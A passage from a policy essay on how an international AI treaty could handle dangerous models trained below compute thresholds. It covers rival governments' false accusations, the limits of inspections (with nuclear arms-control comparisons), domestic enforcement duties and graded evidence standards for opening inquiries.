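| Duties on large developers | Cover all its models | Miss it | Miss it |
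| Cluster registration | Reveals the hardware but not the model | Reveals the hardware if the cluster is large enough | Makes large enough sites unlawful, if officials find them |
| Audits of compute use | Cover the company but may miss single runs | Miss it unless small firms have auditors too | Miss it |
| Designation clause | Covers the model after notice | Covers the model after notice | Works only if the agency learns of it |

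For leading companies, permanent duties and audits should work better than a catch-all clause, because they don't depend on anyone becoming suspicious. A designation clause would be most useful against a small company with a capable model. A treaty with a low trigger would need the clause less, but would burden harmless projects more.

### Accusations between rivals

A company that thinks its regulator has treated it unfairly can usually go to court. Two rival governments may have no court that both accept, so a vague duty is more dangerous in a treaty than in national law.

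Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. Their second article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), argues that governments can constrain development in ways they can verify, report and audit. This case is easier to make for numerical limits than for duties that depend on purpose. A government has much less reason to hold back if it can't tell whether its rival is doing the same.

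Some invented figures show how vague wording could destabilise an agreement. Suppose each government examines 50 of the other's projects a year and wrongly finds a violation in 2 per cent of the harmless ones. If all 50 are harmless, the chance of at least one false accusation in a year is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

With a numerical limit and an error rate of 0.1 per cent, the chance would be about 5 per cent. Some accusations may also be dishonest. A government that wanted to hold back a rival's best start-up could accuse it of building a dangerous model while ignoring a similar company at home.

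Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on the risk that each company may create to be the ideal policy, but they admit that it has a related weakness. Because assessing risk is subjective, they say, the policy is less robust to "government malice and/or incompetence". This concern is already serious within one country, and it is worse between rival countries.

Treaty drafters could reduce the danger by limiting the clause to a closed list of capabilities and requiring an accuser to run the same tests on its own comparable models. They could also keep the treaty's other limits in force during a dispute, so neither side could use an accusation as an excuse to abandon them. These safeguards would make selective accusations harder to make, but couldn't prevent them entirely.

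### Inspecting small projects

Disagreements over inspections have prevented a wider agreement before. According to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), the American and Soviet positions on a comprehensive nuclear test ban in early 1963 differed on a single number, the annual quota of on-site inspections. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. That August they signed a narrower treaty that left underground tests legal and provided for no inspections.

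The United States and the Soviet Union later accepted much more intrusive inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah (Uppsala University, 2026). Both governments knew which factory they wanted to watch, and a missile is hard to remove unnoticed. The location of a below-threshold AI project may be unknown, and its staff can send the finished model abroad over the internet. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and the analogy is certainly weak for inspections.

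Governments also have more reasons to refuse inspections of small projects. An inspector might see a hospital's patient records or a trade secret that a start-up depends on, and a rival state could use the visit for espionage. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, no country has to accept more than 20 inspections a year. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100 H100s. A country with only 1,000 of them would have to accept inspections of at most 2 per cent each year. Officials would therefore need evidence to choose sites, and a government would more readily accept questions and requests for records than a visit.

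Inspectors who do get in may still be unable to establish what a project is for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that compute can be measured by operations per second, memory and the connections among devices. There are no such definite measures of purpose. Dean and Larsen find it hard "to give a crisp definition" of work that advances AI capabilities, even with a company's complete logs.

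A clause based on capability partly avoids this problem, since an inspector can test a model without knowing why the developer trained it. The parties would need to agree in advance on the tests and on how much compute the model may use in them. Otherwise the accuser could test the model with far more compute than the accused did, and both could honestly report different results.

### Who should have the duties

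The clause should bind both states and companies. A clause that covered only what governments do themselves would miss almost all commercial AI, while one that only required governments to regulate companies would miss military laboratories, where a government has the strongest reason to be lenient with itself.

A treaty would normally reach companies through national law. Each member would have to empower an authority to issue notices, require records and stop a project while it decides. The member would also have to apply the same approval rule to its own laboratories. Companies would have to obey a notice, and cloud providers would have to report evidence of a listed danger. This is close to Belfield's proposal for national rules supervised by an international agency. Lifland and colleagues also think it may be good to start with domestic rules and expand them into international ones,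 which would give officials practice before they had to answer accusations from abroad.

National law may limit what a treaty can require. In the United States, a rule requiring developers to get approval before publishing a model could face a free-speech challenge, and a company that lost its permission could demand a fair procedure.

The treaty should require governments to have a working law, investigate credible reports and act on what they find. A government that ignored a detailed warning about a secret project would be in breach even if it had no part in the project. But a government shouldn't be in breach merely because somebody in its territory evaded the rules. If every one of these evasions counted as a violation by the state, officials would have a reason not to look for secret projects, much like an exporter who avoids learning what a customer wants the goods for.

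### What evidence should permit an inquiry

Dangerous projects are probably rare, so most projects flagged on weak evidence will be harmless. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 projects below the trigger are dangerous, and that a warning sign appears in half of the dangerous projects and 2 per cent of the harmless ones. It will appear in 10 dangerous projects and about 20 harmless ones, so only about a third of the projects with the sign are dangerous. If a second, independent sign appears at the same rates, about 93 per cent of the projects with both signs are dangerous, but only five of the 20 dangerous projects will have both.

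These invented figures support a low standard for asking questions and a higher one for entering a building. One specific, credible sign should be enough for the agency to send written questions to the national authority. Examples are a published test result that matches a reference model, a first-hand report from an employee, or a cloud provider's records showing that one owner is paying for several linked jobs. The number of chips a company owns shouldn't be enough by itself, nor should its nationality or its hiring of well-known researchers.

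A demand for training records should require either a second sign from an independent source or a failure to answer the questions. A news article and an anonymous tip that repeats it would count as one source. A site inspection should require evidence that the records are false or missing, and some reason to think the proof is at that site.

Intelligence reports could start an inquiry, but they shouldn't be enough for a finding against a company. Dutch courts require other evidence alongside intelligence, and a treaty body should do the same so that the company has something it can answer. The agency should also have to close an inquiry after a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, unless it finds something new. Otherwise, a government could keep a rival's company under suspicion for years without having to prove anything.
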